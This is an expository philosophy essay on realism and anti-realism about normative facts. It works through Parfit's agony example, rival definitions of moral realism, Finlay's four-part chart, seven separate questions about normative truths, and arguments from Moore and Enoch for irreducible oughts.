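# Realism and Anti-Realism about Normativity: The Separate Claims and How They Combine

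## What a normative fact would be

Metaethics is the branch of philosophy that asks what ethical claims mean, whether any are true, what could make them true, and how anyone could know them. It leaves to ethics proper such questions as whether assisted suicide is permissible or how much a person should give to charity. McPherson and Plunkett, in *The Nature and Explanatory Ambitions of Metaethics*, describe the aim of metaethics as explaining how ethical thought and talk "fits into reality". Much of the field divides over whether there are facts about what people ought to do, believe and value. People who think there are such facts are usually called realists and those who deny it anti-realists, though both words have several meanings. The dispute is hard to follow without a fairly exact idea of what such a fact would be.

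A claim is normative if it concerns what someone ought to do, believe or value, or what there is reason to do, believe or value. "The stove is hot" is not normative, because it reports a temperature, which a thermometer could confirm. "You ought not to touch it" is normative, because it is about how to act, and no thermometer reading includes that. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normativity in Metaethics*, "I shouldn't drink another Dr. Pepper" is about the speaker's reasons, while "I've had two already", taken by itself, is not.

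The word "ought" does not always signal a normative fact. Someone who says that the train ought to be here by now is only making a prediction. There is also no agreed definition that would identify the normative uses to someone who did not already understand them. Finlay (2019), in *Defining Normativity*, reviews the candidate definitions and finds that philosophers routinely conflate several meanings of "normative". He quotes John Broome, who says he has to assume his readers "know a normative ought when you meet one". Most writers therefore use examples instead of a definition.

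### Reasons, oughts and values

Philosophers distinguish normative reasons, which count in favour of an act, a belief or an attitude, from motivating reasons, which move people to act. The two can differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a Chancellor who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The fact that the tax will reduce child obesity is a normative reason for her to introduce it. If she is corrupt and introduces it because her husband's low-sugar drinks company will profit, his profit is her motivating reason, but it is not a normative reason for her, as Chancellor, to introduce the tax. From here on, "reason" means a normative reason.

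On the usual view, such a reason must come from a fact, not merely from a belief. In *Rationality and Reasons*, Derek Parfit (2001) imagines falsely believing that his hotel is on fire. It may be rational for him to jump into the canal, but he has no reason to jump; he only thinks he does. If the canal is frozen and he hasn't noticed, he has a reason not to jump, but it cannot motivate him because he doesn't know about it.

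Reasons can conflict. The fact that a joke is funny is a reason to tell it, and the fact that it will embarrass someone is a reason not to. If the embarrassment outweighs the fun, you ought not to tell it. If neither reason outweighs the other, you may tell it, but it is not true that you ought to. On this view, what you ought to do depends on how all the reasons weigh against each other.

Claims about what is good or bad are closely related to claims about reasons, though philosophers disagree about how. Parfit, in *Normativity*, holds that to call suffering bad is to say that we have reason to prevent or relieve it, or that we ought to if we can. Others, following G. E. Moore, take goodness to be a separate property, which may then give us reasons. Parfit thinks that every attempt to explain one of these notions ends up using another. He observes that many diseases are bad because they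 cause suffering, but that nobody can say what makes suffering bad.

Oughts also differ in subject. A moral ought concerns matters such as what we owe to other people. For example, you ought to keep your promise. A prudential ought concerns your own good over time. Someone who needs a medicine to protect his health prudentially ought to take it, even if he finds it hard to care about the years ahead. An epistemic ought concerns belief. A suspect's fingerprints on a gun are a reason to believe that he held it, whatever anyone would like to be true. A person could doubt that there are moral facts and still accept prudential and epistemic ones, though people sometimes discuss moral facts as if they were the only normative facts.

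### Everyone's reason to avoid agony

Parfit's favourite example is prudential. In *On What Matters* (2011) he claims that "we always have a reason to want to avoid being in agony", and he means "always" strictly. Suppose a man will be in agony next month unless he takes a pill today, but he does not care, and would still not care after thinking it through with full information. Parfit claims that the man still has a reason to want to avoid the agony.

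Parfit uses the example to argue against the view that all of a person's reasons come from what he now wants, or would now want after informed deliberation. On that view, this man has no reason to take the pill. But he plainly has one, Parfit argues, so the view is false. Sobel (2011), in *Parfit's Case against Subjectivism*, thinks the argument fails because a theory that bases reasons on attitudes can account for this one. He accepts the claim about agony, though, and explains that it makes a better test than morality because many philosophers will allow that a ruthless person might have no reason to be moral, while hardly anyone wants to say that a person might have no reason to avoid being in agony.

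For the claim to state a fact of the irreducible kind that Parfit has in mind, two facts would have to exist. The first is the ordinary fact that the man will be in agony. Nobody in the dispute denies facts like that, and a doctor could establish it. The second is the fact that his coming agony counts in favour of his wanting to avoid it. Finlay draws the same distinction with a more everyday example, in which it is raining and the rain is a reason to open your umbrella. The rain is just weather, and its *being a reason* is the normative part. Philosophers use "normativity", in its most abstract sense, to mean whatever rain's being a reason has in common with pain's being bad. When they ask whether there are normative facts, they are nearly always asking about something's being a reason.

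Michael Smith, who rejects Parfit's view, explains in *Parfit's Mistaken Metaethics* that it commits Parfit to a relation of giving a reason. This relation holds between facts on one side and beliefs, desires, aims and acts on the other, and it cannot be defined, analysed or reduced to anything else. (Broome notes in *Giving reasons and given reasons* that Parfit prefers to say that a fact *gives* us a reason where most philosophers would say that it *is* one, but the difference matters little here.) An irreducible ought, then, is a normative fact that is not identical with any fact statable in non-normative terms.

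Parfit concedes that such facts would be very unusual. No experiment could test for them and no law of nature would explain them. They would also be necessary. If agony is bad, there could not be a world in which agony was otherwise just the same but was not bad. He compares this to arithmetic, where 5 plus 3 could not have failed to equal 8.

This last point matters because of a challenge from the Oxford moral philosopher R. M. Hare. Hare asked his readers to imagine one world with values built into its fabric and another in which those values "have been annihilated", while people in both go on caring about exactly the same things. He thought there would be no difference between the two worlds, and concluded that talk of objective values has no content. Parfit replies that the two worlds cannot both be possible. If agony is bad, it is bad in every possible world, and if the idea of its being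 bad makes no sense, it is bad in none. An empiricist could use Hare's method to argue that the necessity of arithmetic adds nothing, since mathematicians in a world without it would reach the same answers, but few people would find that persuasive. Parfit's reply seems right, but it only removes one argument that irreducible facts are unintelligible. It gives no reason to think there are any such facts, and Parfit says he has left that question undecided.

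### Reduction, supervenience and dependence on attitudes

Everything above depends on what "irreducible" means, which is easiest to explain with an example of a reduction. Long before anyone knew its chemistry, people could identify water as the stuff that fills rivers and falls as rain. Chemists then discovered that this stuff is H2O. "Water" and "H2O" refer to the same substance, rather than to two substances that always occur together, even though the words differ in meaning and a person can understand one without having heard of the other. A reduction is the discovery, or the claim, that a thing we knew under one description is the same as a thing we can describe in other terms.

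To reduce the normative is to make the same claim about reasons or values. The crudest example is the theory McPherson and Plunkett call Simple Subjectivism. In its fullest form, it is the view that for something to be good, relative to a person, just is for that person to approve of it. Most philosophers in the field think it indefensible, but its simplicity makes it useful for teaching. A subtler proposal is that for a man to have a reason to take the pill just is for it to be true that he would want to take it if he knew the facts and thought clearly. If a proposal of this sort is correct, there are facts about reasons, and they are psychological facts.

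Parfit resists analysing the concept of a reason partly because he thinks nobody can explain it without going in a circle: a reason is what "counts in favour", and to count in favour is to give a reason. Smith doubts that this holds even for the simplest cases. A reason for belief looks very much like evidence, a fact that makes the belief more likely to be true, and we already have well-developed theories of evidence and probability. If reasons for belief can be analysed and reasons for desire cannot, he argues, then the concept of a reason lumps together unrelated things, like the concept of being either a number or a dog. Smith admits that he is not sure how the details of the analysis should go, and they matter. If "evidence" turns out to mean "what we ought to be guided by in forming beliefs", the analysis has only replaced one normative word with another.

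Reduction is easy to confuse with a weaker relation, supervenience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience in Ethics* gives the example of a bank manager who wrongfully embezzles a client's money. If a second act were exactly like the first, with the same sum, method, betrayal of trust and consequences, it seems that it must be wrong too. Wrongness supervenes on the other features of a case if two cases cannot differ in whether they are wrong without differing in some other way. Pekka Vayrynen (2016) applies the same idea to prudential and aesthetic values and to reasons in general. In the agony example, if one man has a reason to take the pill, so does his exact duplicate in exactly duplicate circumstances.

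Almost everybody in the dispute accepts some version of the claim that normative facts cannot vary on their own. This leaves open whether they are the same facts as the ones they vary with. If they are, as reductionists hold, that would immediately explain why they cannot vary independently, just as water cannot vary independently of H2O if it is H2O. Someone who believes in irreducible normative facts has to explain this in some other way.

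Supervenience also leaves open whether the normative facts depend on us, because the duplicate case would duplicate people's attitudes too. A fact is attitude-independent (some writers say "stance-independent") when it is not made true by what anyone wants, approves or believes, or would want, approve or believe under ideal conditions. The heat of the stove is attitude-independent, while the fashionableness of a hat depends on people's attitudes.

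In the agony example, agony itself already involves an attitude. As Sobel explains, Parfit thinks that the conscious state of having a sensation one intensely dislikes is bad, but that no sensation is bad in itself. So if nobody disliked anything, there would be no agony to avoid. Parfit would say that the claim that a man has reason to avoid future agony is still attitude-independent in the relevant sense, because the man's dislike next month helps to make his state one of agony, but neither his wants today nor anybody's approval makes the claim true. Sobel disputes, among other things, whether that division can hold.

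Irreducibility and attitude-independence are separate matters, though people often assume that they go together. Parfit points out that someone could hold that we have a reason to do something only if it might fulfil one of our desires, and also that our having this reason is a further, irreducibly normative fact. That fact would be irreducible but would depend on our attitudes. Conversely, someone might identify the badness of agony with the damage it does to a living body. This is probably not a very good theory, but if it were true, the badness of agony would be a biological fact and would not depend on anyone's attitudes toward it.

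### Chess, etiquette and authority

Nobody doubts that some norms exist. A knight in chess may not move diagonally, and a player who moves it that way has played incorrectly. In that thin sense there are facts about what one ought to do with a knight, and they raise no deep puzzle, since people made up the rules. McPherson (2016), in *Authoritatively Normative Concepts*, shows how easy it is to create such norms by inventing one that requires players to touch their nose while playing any chess move. It is clear what would violate this norm, and chess players violate it constantly, but nobody has any reason to mind.

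Moral norms, unlike the rules of chess, are often thought to have authority, meaning that they bind an agent whatever the agent wants. If moving the knight diagonally would somehow save a life, you ought to move it diagonally, and the fact that the rules forbid it hardly counts. Philippa Foot's example of etiquette shows that a norm can lack authority even if one cannot escape it by ceasing to care. A guest who is indifferent to manners and answers an invitation rudely has still been rude, so the norms of etiquette apply to him regardless of his wishes, but it does not follow that he has any reason to comply.

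McPherson illustrates the missing element with a case called Sticky Situation. You conclude that you morally ought to stay and help, but that you prudentially ought to take the money and run. You then ask yourself what you ought to do, given all this. You cannot be asking what you morally or prudentially ought to do, because you think you already know both answers. You seem to be asking about an ought that would settle the matter. McPherson calls an ought that plays this role "authoritative". Unlike the definition above, his usage allows this authority to rest on the agent's own desires. Some philosophers deny that there is any such further ought.

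Authority is also different from psychological power. Parfit accuses many writers of confusing the two, including Thomas Nagel in his first book. In one of Parfit's examples, you can save your life only by jumping from a burning building. You may see that you should jump but stay where you are out of terror. It is still true that you should jump, even though believing it didn't move you. As Parfit puts it, "Even if we don't care, we should." Similarly, when people do terrible things without a qualm, their acts can be wrong even if the wrongness has no effect on them.

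### Whether anything matters

Parfit opens the same essay with a story of Hare's that shows why people care which of these facts exist. A young Swiss guest in Hare's house read a book by Camus and concluded in despair that nothing matters. Hare asked him what the word "matters" is for, and got him to agree that we use it to express concern. He then pointed out that the young man was concerned about a number of things, as nearly everyone is. The next morning the guest ate a hearty breakfast. Parfit thinks the cure worked by changing the subject, since there is a use of "matters" that Hare does not understand. On Hare's account, there was nothing to find beyond the guest's concerns, and he could not have been mistaken in what he cared about in the way that someone can get a sum wrong. If there are normative facts of the kind Parfit describes, the guest might have cared about the wrong things,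 or failed to care about something he had every reason to care about, and so might anyone who has devoted a life to a cause. If there are no such facts, but people who speak of what matters have been trying to state them, then the guest was right that nothing matters.

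## The seven questions that the word "realism" runs together

Suppose someone thinks that the man in Parfit's example has a reason to take the pill regardless of what he wants, and that this fact is irreducible. She is a realist on almost any definition. Suppose instead that she bases all reasons on what people would want after informed thought. She still believes that many claims about reasons are true, but on her view their truth depends on attitudes. Philosophers have classed views like this both as realist and as anti-realist, sometimes in different articles of the same encyclopedia. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* quotes Crispin Wright's complaint that a philosopher who announces that she is a realist about ethics has "accomplished little more than to clear her throat". Most of the definitions below are of *moral* realism, but they carry over to other kinds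 of reasons and oughts.

### Rival definitions

*The Many Moral Realisms* (Sayre-McCord 1986) gives the most permissive of the standard definitions. A realist about some class of claims thinks that the claims, taken literally, are true or false, and that some of them are true, and "nothing more" is required. That leaves two ways to be an anti-realist. Non-cognitivists deny that the claims are true or false. A. J. Ayer, for example, thought that if I tell you that you acted wrongly in stealing some money, I state only that you stole it. Error theorists accept that the claims are attempts to state facts but think that none of them succeeds, as atheists think about claims concerning God's will.

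Many philosophers would add that the truths must not depend on our minds. Sayre-McCord leaves this out because he wants a definition that works for every subject, and it would be strange if nobody could be a realist about pain merely because pain is mental. Similarly, there are truths about whether an act is illegal, even though they depend on what some society has enacted. He therefore counts Hobbes as a realist, although Hobbes took "good" to mean something like "good for me, given what I desire". Sayre-McCord finds this implausible as an account of what people mean, since two people with different desires seem able to agree that a thing is simply good, but he still classifies it as a form of realism.

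The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism* includes independence in its definition of realism. A realist about the moon thinks that the moon exists and is spherical, and that this does not depend on what anyone says or thinks. An error theorist about morality rejects the existence claim. A subjectivist, who thinks that moral facts are facts about people's attitudes, typically accepts existence but rejects independence, and so is not a realist on this definition.

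Sayre-McCord thinks the independence test is too strict for psychology. A belief trivially depends on someone's believing something, and that sort of dependence shouldn't count against realism, so psychology needs special handling. Dunaway, in *Realism and Objectivity*, thinks the test is too lax there. Nothing depends on itself, he reasons, so the mental does not depend on the mental, and every theory of the mind passes. Even behaviourism would pass, though it reduces pain to dispositions to scream, grimace and so on, and few people would call that realism about pain. Neither objection does much to show that independence is unimportant in ethics, where Parfit and the subjectivist plainly disagree about it.

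*Moral Anti-Realism* also requires independence, or "objectivity", for realism, and openly conflicts with its companion article in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Moral Realism* (2005). Sayre-McCord, who wrote the companion, kept truth-aptness and truth as the defining conditions when he revised it in July 2026. Gideon Rosen had earlier proposed calling the weaker view "minimal" realism and the stronger one "robust" realism. These terms would remove the conflict if everyone adopted them, but not everyone has.

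Christian Miller, in *The Conditions of Moral Realism* (2009), removes a different condition. He thinks that realism requires only that there be objective moral facts, and that it requires nothing of moral language. If someone believes that slavery is objectively wrong, she is a realist, even if she also thinks that people who use the word "wrong" are mostly venting disapproval, or that some false assumption makes everything they say with it untrue. The idea is less odd than it sounds. There were facts about combustion while chemists were still explaining it by phlogiston, a substance that doesn't exist. (Guy Kahane has also argued for separating meaning from existence in this way.)

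### Finlay's chart

Finlay (2007), in *Four Faces of Moral Realism*, doubts that all these views have anything in common beyond the vague idea that morality, in some form, is in some way independent of people's attitudes or practices. He charts four kinds of moral realism from weakest to strongest, using a series of questions. People who answer "no" to a question go no further along the chart.

*Semantic* realism comes first. It is the view that moral claims have truth values that do not depend on anyone's attitudes towards those claims. Expressivists reject it. Finlay's example is Mark Timmons, who calls moral claims true, but only from the standpoint of someone who already has moral attitudes. Timmons thinks they are neither true nor false when viewed from outside all such attitudes.

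The next kind, *ontological* realism, involves two questions. The first is whether moral claims aim to describe moral facts. Hilary Putnam thinks that moral claims are true or false but do not aim to describe moral facts, at least when they use general words such as "good" and "ought". On his pragmatist view, a moral claim is true because a correct way of solving some practical problem leads to it. Finlay compares this to musical chairs, where the last player sitting is the winner because everyone has played properly, and there was no earlier fact about who the winner was for the game to reveal. The second question is whether moral claims ever succeed in describing moral facts. The error theorist Richard Joyce thinks that they aim to but never succeed.

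The third kind is *metaphysical* realism, the view that moral facts do not consist in anyone's attitudes, actual or ideal. This is the first kind that Michael Smith rejects, because he thinks that moral facts are facts about what a fully rational and informed version of each person would want the actual person to do. He can still accept the claim at the top of the chart, that the truth value of a moral claim does not depend on attitudes towards that claim. On his view, if my ideal self would want me to keep a promise, then I ought to keep it, whatever anyone thinks of the claim that I ought to, even though the fact this claim reports is a fact about attitudes.

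*Normative* realism, at the bottom, adds that moral facts have authority over people independently of what they want. T. M. Scanlon and Russ Shafer-Landau accept this. Finlay counts Philippa Foot and Paul Bloomfield as rejecting it. They think moral goodness is a condition of character that suits human beings to their natural purposes. They compare it to health, which has no special authority over someone who doesn't care about it.

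Finlay pairs this last question with another, whether moral facts reduce to nonmoral facts, and marks the two as a close but inexact match. People who believe in authority usually deny reduction, and vice versa. He admits that the match is poor for Foot and Bloomfield, who do try to show that reason requires us to be moral. Nicholas Sturgeon and David Brink fit even less well, because they hold that moral properties are irreducible but not that morality has authority over people regardless of what they want. The chart also doesn't show that error theorists agree with people like Shafer-Landau about what moral facts would have to be like, and disagree only about whether there are any. It therefore seems better to ask about authority and irreducibility separately, and to add a question about uniqueness, which the chart leaves out.

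### The seven questions

1. Are normative claims truth-apt, that is, capable of being true or false?
2. Are some positive normative claims true?
3. Are they made true by normative properties, in some sense weightier than the claims' simply being true?
4. Are the truths attitude-independent?
5. Are they irreducible?
6. Do they have authority?
7. Are they unique, so that there is one privileged set of them and not many rival sets?

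The list could also include, for example, moral knowledge, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* includes among the traditional points of dispute. It is not on the list because someone can believe that there are normative facts and doubt that anybody is justified in believing any particular one.

Parfit claims that the man has a reason to take the pill. Someone who answers "no" to question 1 thinks that this claim expresses something, perhaps a plan to avoid agony if one is ever in his position, and is not a candidate for truth. An error theorist about all reasons thinks that it is a candidate for truth but is false. Question 2 has to be about *positive* claims because this error theorist also thinks it is true that the man has no reason to take the pill. Most error theorists, including Joyce and J. L. Mackie, are error theorists only about morality and could accept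 the claim about agony, so it is safest to ask the seven questions separately about moral, prudential and epistemic claims.

Question 3 is needed because of minimalism about truth, the view that calling a claim true adds nothing to making the claim. If minimalism is correct, an expressivist who will say that the man has a reason can also say that it is *true* that he has one, and even that it is a *fact*, without believing in anything further. She can then answer "yes" to the first two questions, which seems to make her a realist by Sayre-McCord's definition. In 1986 he tried to prevent this by requiring "true" to mean the same in ethics as everywhere else, but someone who is a minimalist about truth everywhere meets that requirement.

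But she does not accept that the man's coming agony stands in a relation of counting in favour to his taking the pill, and that the claim is true *because* this relation holds. It is hard to say what this "because" means. Sayre-McCord considers the proposal that for a realist the properties in question play some fundamental part in explanations, but doubts that this is what people have been arguing about. Another proposal is that real facts are the absolutely fundamental ones, which hold in virtue of nothing else. As Dunaway points out, nobody who reduces ethics to something less than fundamental could then be a realist about it. That would exclude Peter Railton, who explains moral facts in terms of psychological ones in a paper called *Moral Realism*. Dunaway is more hopeful about a comparative test, on which a realist takes a subject to be more fundamental than it is on rival theories.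 Question 3 remains the least precise of the seven, but without it there may be no way to tell a minimalist expressivist from Parfit.

The subjectivist disagrees on question 4. A subjectivist who wants to say that the man has a reason can point out that, although he doesn't care now, next month he will badly want the agony to stop. If that future desire makes the claim true, its truth depends on an attitude. Question 5 is whether his having a reason reduces to some fact about, say, his desires or his body.

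The claim that the man has a *reason* doesn't settle question 6, because in one sense every kind of ought brings reasons with it, as etiquette brings reasons of etiquette. In Joyce's example, which Finlay reports, a gladiator named Celadus has a code that forbids him to fling sand in his opponent's eyes. If flinging sand is the only way to save his life, then he *really* ought to fling it. The question is whether the man with the pill has a reason like Celadus's reason to save his life or only one like Celadus's reason to fight by the rules. If it is the second kind, taking the pill would be prudent, but a man who didn't care about prudence could ignore that without making any mistake.

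To illustrate question 7, suppose that there are facts about *nearsons* as well as facts about reasons. Nearsons are very like reasons, except that nothing that will happen after today can count as one. The man has a reason to take the pill but no nearson to take it. Does anything make reasons privileged, apart from our interest in them? Someone who answers "no" can accept that the claim about agony is true, attitude-independent and irreducible, and still think that it belongs to one of many rival sets of claims. Justin Clarke-Doane calls this privilege "objectivity", a word that others use for attitude-independence. Relativism is a separate issue. *Moral Anti-Realism* describes a relativist who thinks that members of different castes have different duties and that this is just how the universe is. She answers "yes" to question 4 and can also answer "yes" to question 7, because a single privileged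 set of facts could assign different duties to different people.

### What each definition requires

| Definition | Questions to which a realist must answer "yes" |
|---|---|
| Sayre-McCord | 1 and 2 |
| Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Realism* | 1, 2 and 4 |
| Miller | 4, asked of the facts themselves, whatever our claims mean |
| Finlay, semantic | 1 |
| Finlay, ontological | 1, 2 and 3 |
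| Finlay, metaphysical | 1, 2, 3 and 4 |
| Finlay, normative | 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6, usually with 5 |

Whether Michael Smith's subjectivism counts as realism depends on the definition. On his account, if all rational people would converge on wanting one another to keep promises, then it is literally true that people ought to keep them. This makes him a realist by Sayre-McCord's definition but an anti-realist by the definition that adds independence. On Finlay's chart he is a realist about the first two matters and an anti-realist about the third. Similarly, Railton called his own position "stark, raving moral realism", but many philosophers think it claims too little to deserve the name, because it holds that moral facts give people reasons to act only if those people have suitable attitudes.

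Finlay's own later theory is a harder case, which Foster and Schroeder (2022), in *Defining Moral Realism*, discuss. On this theory the word "ought" can stand for different properties in different conversations. The properties themselves are mostly attitude-independent, but our desires typically determine which of them we are talking about. Finlay calls this realism, and the definitions offered by Michael Rea and David Enoch, which concentrate on independence, seem to allow it. Laura and François Schroeter's definition excludes it because they require each normative term to pick out one specific property. (That is close to uniqueness but not the same, since all of us might be talking about one set of facts while rival sets existed that nobody talked about.)

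Foster and Schroeder conclude that nobody can define moral realism once and for all, and that nobody needs to. People who share enough assumptions can argue productively using a definition that an outsider would reject, just as people who have never thought of sporks can talk about forks and spoons without settling what a spork is. They observe that before Mackie's 1977 book, a definition only had to contrast realism with non-cognitivism and subjectivism, and that afterwards it also had to exclude the error theory. This history seems right, and the seven questions also depend on which theories are known. Question 3 would have looked pointless in the 1930s, when emotivists denied that moral sentences could be true, and some future theory may call for an eighth question. Others would rather replace the labels altogether. But when two people's assumptions differ, as Smith's and Parfit's do,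 asking each of them the separate questions is quicker than asking whether he is a realist.

### What logic permits

Seven yes-or-no questions have 2⁷, or 128, possible patterns of answers, but these amount to 34 distinct positions. The 64 patterns that begin with "no" are all one position, because if normative claims cannot be true, there are no normative truths to be independent, irreducible or anything else, and questions 2 to 7 do not arise. The 32 patterns that begin with "yes" and then "no" are also one position, the error theory, and for the same reason questions 3 to 7 do not arise. The remaining 32 begin with two yeses, and each is a separate position that is logically possible.

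The count of 34 positions depends on taking questions 3 to 7 to be about the truths that our claims state. Miller could object that there might be normative facts that our claims fail to state. Questions 3 to 7 would then still arise after a "no" to question 1 or 2, and there would be more than 34 positions.

A "no" to question 3 does not make questions 4 to 7 lapse either. Relaxed realists answer "no" to it and "yes" to several of the others, because they think there are irreducible normative truths that need no metaphysical backing. Finlay finds this position incoherent because he thinks that saying there are such facts is already making a metaphysical claim. Whether he is right depends on what "weightier" means in question 3, and counting patterns of answers cannot settle that. The 34 positions are only the logically consistent combinations of answers. Many of them have probably never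 had a defender, and philosophers actually argue about whether there are further links between the answers.

The most contested of these links is between authority and irreducibility. Shafer-Landau and others argue that moral demands give us reasons that hold regardless of what we want and that we cannot rationally discount. They also argue that no fact describable in nonmoral terms could give us such reasons, and conclude that moral facts, if there are any, are irreducible. Reductionists can reject either premise. Most reject the first, and so answer "no" to question 6. They allow that a person who doesn't care about morality may sometimes disregard it without being irrational.

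Foot and Bloomfield reject the second premise. Bloomfield thinks that anything with a job ought to do it, and that human beings have natural ends, so there are natural facts about what they ought to do. Finlay asks why we ought to pursue those ends. If we answer that they serve some further natural end, the same question arises about that end. If we answer that morality requires us to pursue them, then the gladiators' code could have authority on the same basis, since it too requires people to follow it. Foot replies that being good is part of being practically rational, so anyone who asks for a reason to be good is asking for a reason to be rational, and there can't be one. But, as Finlay says, a person can sensibly wonder whether she has enough reason to perform her natural human functions well.

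These objections seem to me strong against Foot and Bloomfield, but they don't show that every reduction must fail. Believers in irreducible facts have no explanation of authority themselves, since they hold that it is a brute fact that some considerations count in favour of some acts. McPherson argues in *Explaining Practical Normativity* that the task of explaining authority should be understood as comparative, and that this gives reductionists and other naturalists reason for optimism. So nobody has established that authority requires irreducibility. The claim that irreducibility implies authority looks even weaker, because a property could be irreducible, as Sturgeon and Brink think moral properties are, without binding anyone who was indifferent to it.

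Joyce proposes another link, between authority and attitudes. He argues that if a demand is unconnected with anything a person values, she can always ask "So what?", and that a demand that leaves this question open has no real authority over her. Scanlon replies that if she accepts that she has a conclusive reason to do something, she cannot coherently ask what reason she has to do it. This seems correct, since it is hard to see what else the man with the pill could be asking for if he accepted that next month's agony gave him a conclusive reason to take it. But Scanlon's reply works only for someone who already accepts that she has such a reason, and Joyce denies that anyone has reasons unconnected with what they value.

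## Robust realism and irreducible oughts

Robust realists answer "yes" to all seven questions. They think that the man in Parfit's example has a reason to take the pill, and that this is as much a fact as his agony. The fact does not reduce to anything about his desires, his body or anybody's approval, and it applies to him even though he doesn't care. The fullest recent defence is in David Enoch's *Taking Morality Seriously* (2011). Enoch believes in irreducible truths, for example that people should care how well their own lives will go and that they shouldn't humiliate one another. In the interview *shameless realism goes robust*, Richard Marshall asked him how his realism differs from other kinds, and Enoch replied, "I go all the way". Russ Shafer-Landau defended a similar view of morality in 2003. Parfit agrees with most of it, though he denies that normative truths have any ontological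 weight.

### Taking moral talk at face value

The case for robust realism begins with how people talk. When two people argue about whether it is wrong to eat meat, each seems to think the other has missed a fact. Enoch complains that rival theories preserve moral talk by interpreting it as less committed to such facts than it appears. If he had to give up robust realism, he would sooner accept an error theory than one of these compromises. But the way people talk cannot show that the facts exist, since astrologers also meant what they said.

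Enoch's next argument is about how we ought to handle conflicts. Suppose two friends can afford only one scoop of ice cream between them, and one prefers chocolate while the other prefers vanilla. Each should be willing to compromise. But if they disagree about whether something is morally wrong, the one who thinks it wrong is often entitled to stand her ground. Enoch argues that if moral claims were only about preferences, the moral disagreement would call for the same compromise as the one about ice cream.

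This is a good argument against the crudest kinds of subjectivism, but Enoch admits that many of his opponents will say they can accommodate the difference. Someone who thinks that moral claims express attitudes can disapprove of cruelty and also disapprove of compromising about it. Someone who identifies wrongness with causing needless suffering can also refuse to compromise, since whether an act causes suffering isn't a matter of preference. So the argument gives some support to attitude-independence but none to irreducibility.

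### Moore's open question argument

The classic argument for irreducibility comes from *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of G. E. Moore's *Principia Ethica* (1903). Moore compares "good" with "yellow". Physicists can say which vibrations of light make us see yellow, but he thinks those vibrations are not what we mean by the word. Similarly, all good things might share some other property without that property being goodness. His argument runs roughly as follows.

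1. Take any proposed definition of "good", such as "pleasant".
2. If "good" meant "pleasant", then to anyone who understood both words, "This is pleasant, but is it good?" would be as pointless as "This is pleasant, but is it pleasant?"
3. People who understand both words can seriously wonder whether something pleasant is good.
4. So "good" does not mean "pleasant".
5. Every other definition fails the same test.
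6. So goodness is a simple property, distinct from anything we can describe in other terms.

Moore also considers a more complicated definition, on which to be good is to be something we desire to desire. We can still ask whether it is good to desire to desire a thing. Moore thinks this is obviously a different question from the more complicated one of whether we desire to desire to desire to desire it.

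The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Non-Naturalism* points out that step 3 seems to beg the question. Anyone who believes that "good" means "pleasant" must deny that the question is open. The argument works better if it starts from the weaker claim that such questions *seem* open to competent speakers, which nearly everyone accepts. Moore's defender can then say that the questions seem open because they are open.

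Other explanations are possible, though. Competent speakers follow rules of grammar that they might not recognise if a linguist stated them, and a correct definition of "good" could be unobvious in the same way. Non-cognitivists' explanation is that a person can agree that something is pleasant without having decided to approve of it. McPherson, in *Semantic Challenges to Normative Realism*, observes that convincing and informative analyses of philosophically important concepts are rare. That supports Moore's claim that definitions of "good" fail, but it also makes the failure less remarkable. Nobody has found an agreed definition of "knowledge" either, and few people conclude that knowledge lies outside the natural world.

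The step from 4 and 5 to 6 is weaker still, because two concepts can pick out one property. Someone who has never studied chemistry can wonder whether water is H2O, even though it is. Similarly, even if no definition of "good" in other terms is correct, goodness might still be a property that we can describe in other terms. Moore's argument is about concepts, so it doesn't settle question 5, which is about facts.

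Parfit replies that the comparison with water fails. The ordinary concept of water is roughly that of *whatever stuff* fills the rivers and falls as rain, which leaves a gap for chemists to fill. He thinks that the concept of a reason has no such gap. When we think that agony gives the man a reason, we are not thinking that it has some property, whichever it may be, that plays a certain role. This does seem to be how the concept strikes people who use it. But if the rules of grammar can escape competent speakers, a gap in a concept might escape them too, so Parfit's reply carries weight only until somebody produces a plausible account of what fills it. (Others have turned Moore's style of question on irreducible facts themselves, and ask whether someone could know them all and still wonder what to do.)

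### What deliberation requires

Enoch's main argument for irreducible truths does not start from the meanings of words. Physicists believe in electrons because their best explanations can't do without them. He thinks that we may believe in irreducible normative truths because deliberation, the activity of working out what to do, can't do without *them*. Worsnip, in *Explanatory Indispensability and Deliberative Indispensability*, sets out the argument in three premises and a conclusion, which in slightly different words are these:

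1. When a project is intrinsically indispensable and something is instrumentally indispensable to it, we are justified in believing that the thing exists.
2. Deliberation is an intrinsically indispensable project.
3. Irreducibly normative truths are instrumentally indispensable to deliberation.
4. So we are justified in believing in irreducibly normative truths.

A project is intrinsically indispensable if giving it up is not a rational option. Something is instrumentally indispensable to a project if removing it would destroy, or at least greatly weaken, our reason to engage in the project.

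The second premise is easy to accept, because a person who stopped deliberating altogether would hardly be living a life. Enoch supports the third by describing what deliberation is like. He says that choosing between a career in law and one in philosophy "feels like trying to make the right choice", unlike taking one of twenty identical cereal boxes off a shelf, and that this feeling makes sense only if there is a right choice to find. He thinks the person's own desires can't determine which choice is right, because while she is deliberating she knows that they are merely her desires.

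Lenman (2014) replies in *Deliberation, Schmeliberation* that deliberating requires only that we care about things. He invents the word "schmeliberation" for trying to do well by the standards our deepest concerns happen to set, with no thought of irreducible truths. Schmeliberation can go well or badly, since someone who chooses her career badly may end up bored, poor and miserable. It also feels just like deliberation, and nothing like taking a box off a shelf. Lenman argues that if Enoch lost his belief in robust realism, he would still care about his family, justice and the book he wants to finish, and would go on working out what to do about them.

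Enoch anticipated this difficulty. Building more into "deliberation" makes it more plausible that deliberation needs irreducible truths, but less plausible that we can't give it up. He hoped to find an account of deliberation that keeps both claims plausible, but Lenman thinks there isn't one.

Lenman seems to be right about most decisions. His view is less helpful for the man with the pill, who could schmeliberate perfectly and still not take it, because he doesn't care about next month's agony. If he asked whether he ought to care, his present concerns could not give him the answer that Parfit thinks is correct. But even if the answer has to come from something other than his concerns, it might come from a natural fact about what is good for him. To rule that out, Enoch needs an argument that no natural fact could settle the question, which returns him to something like Moore's argument.

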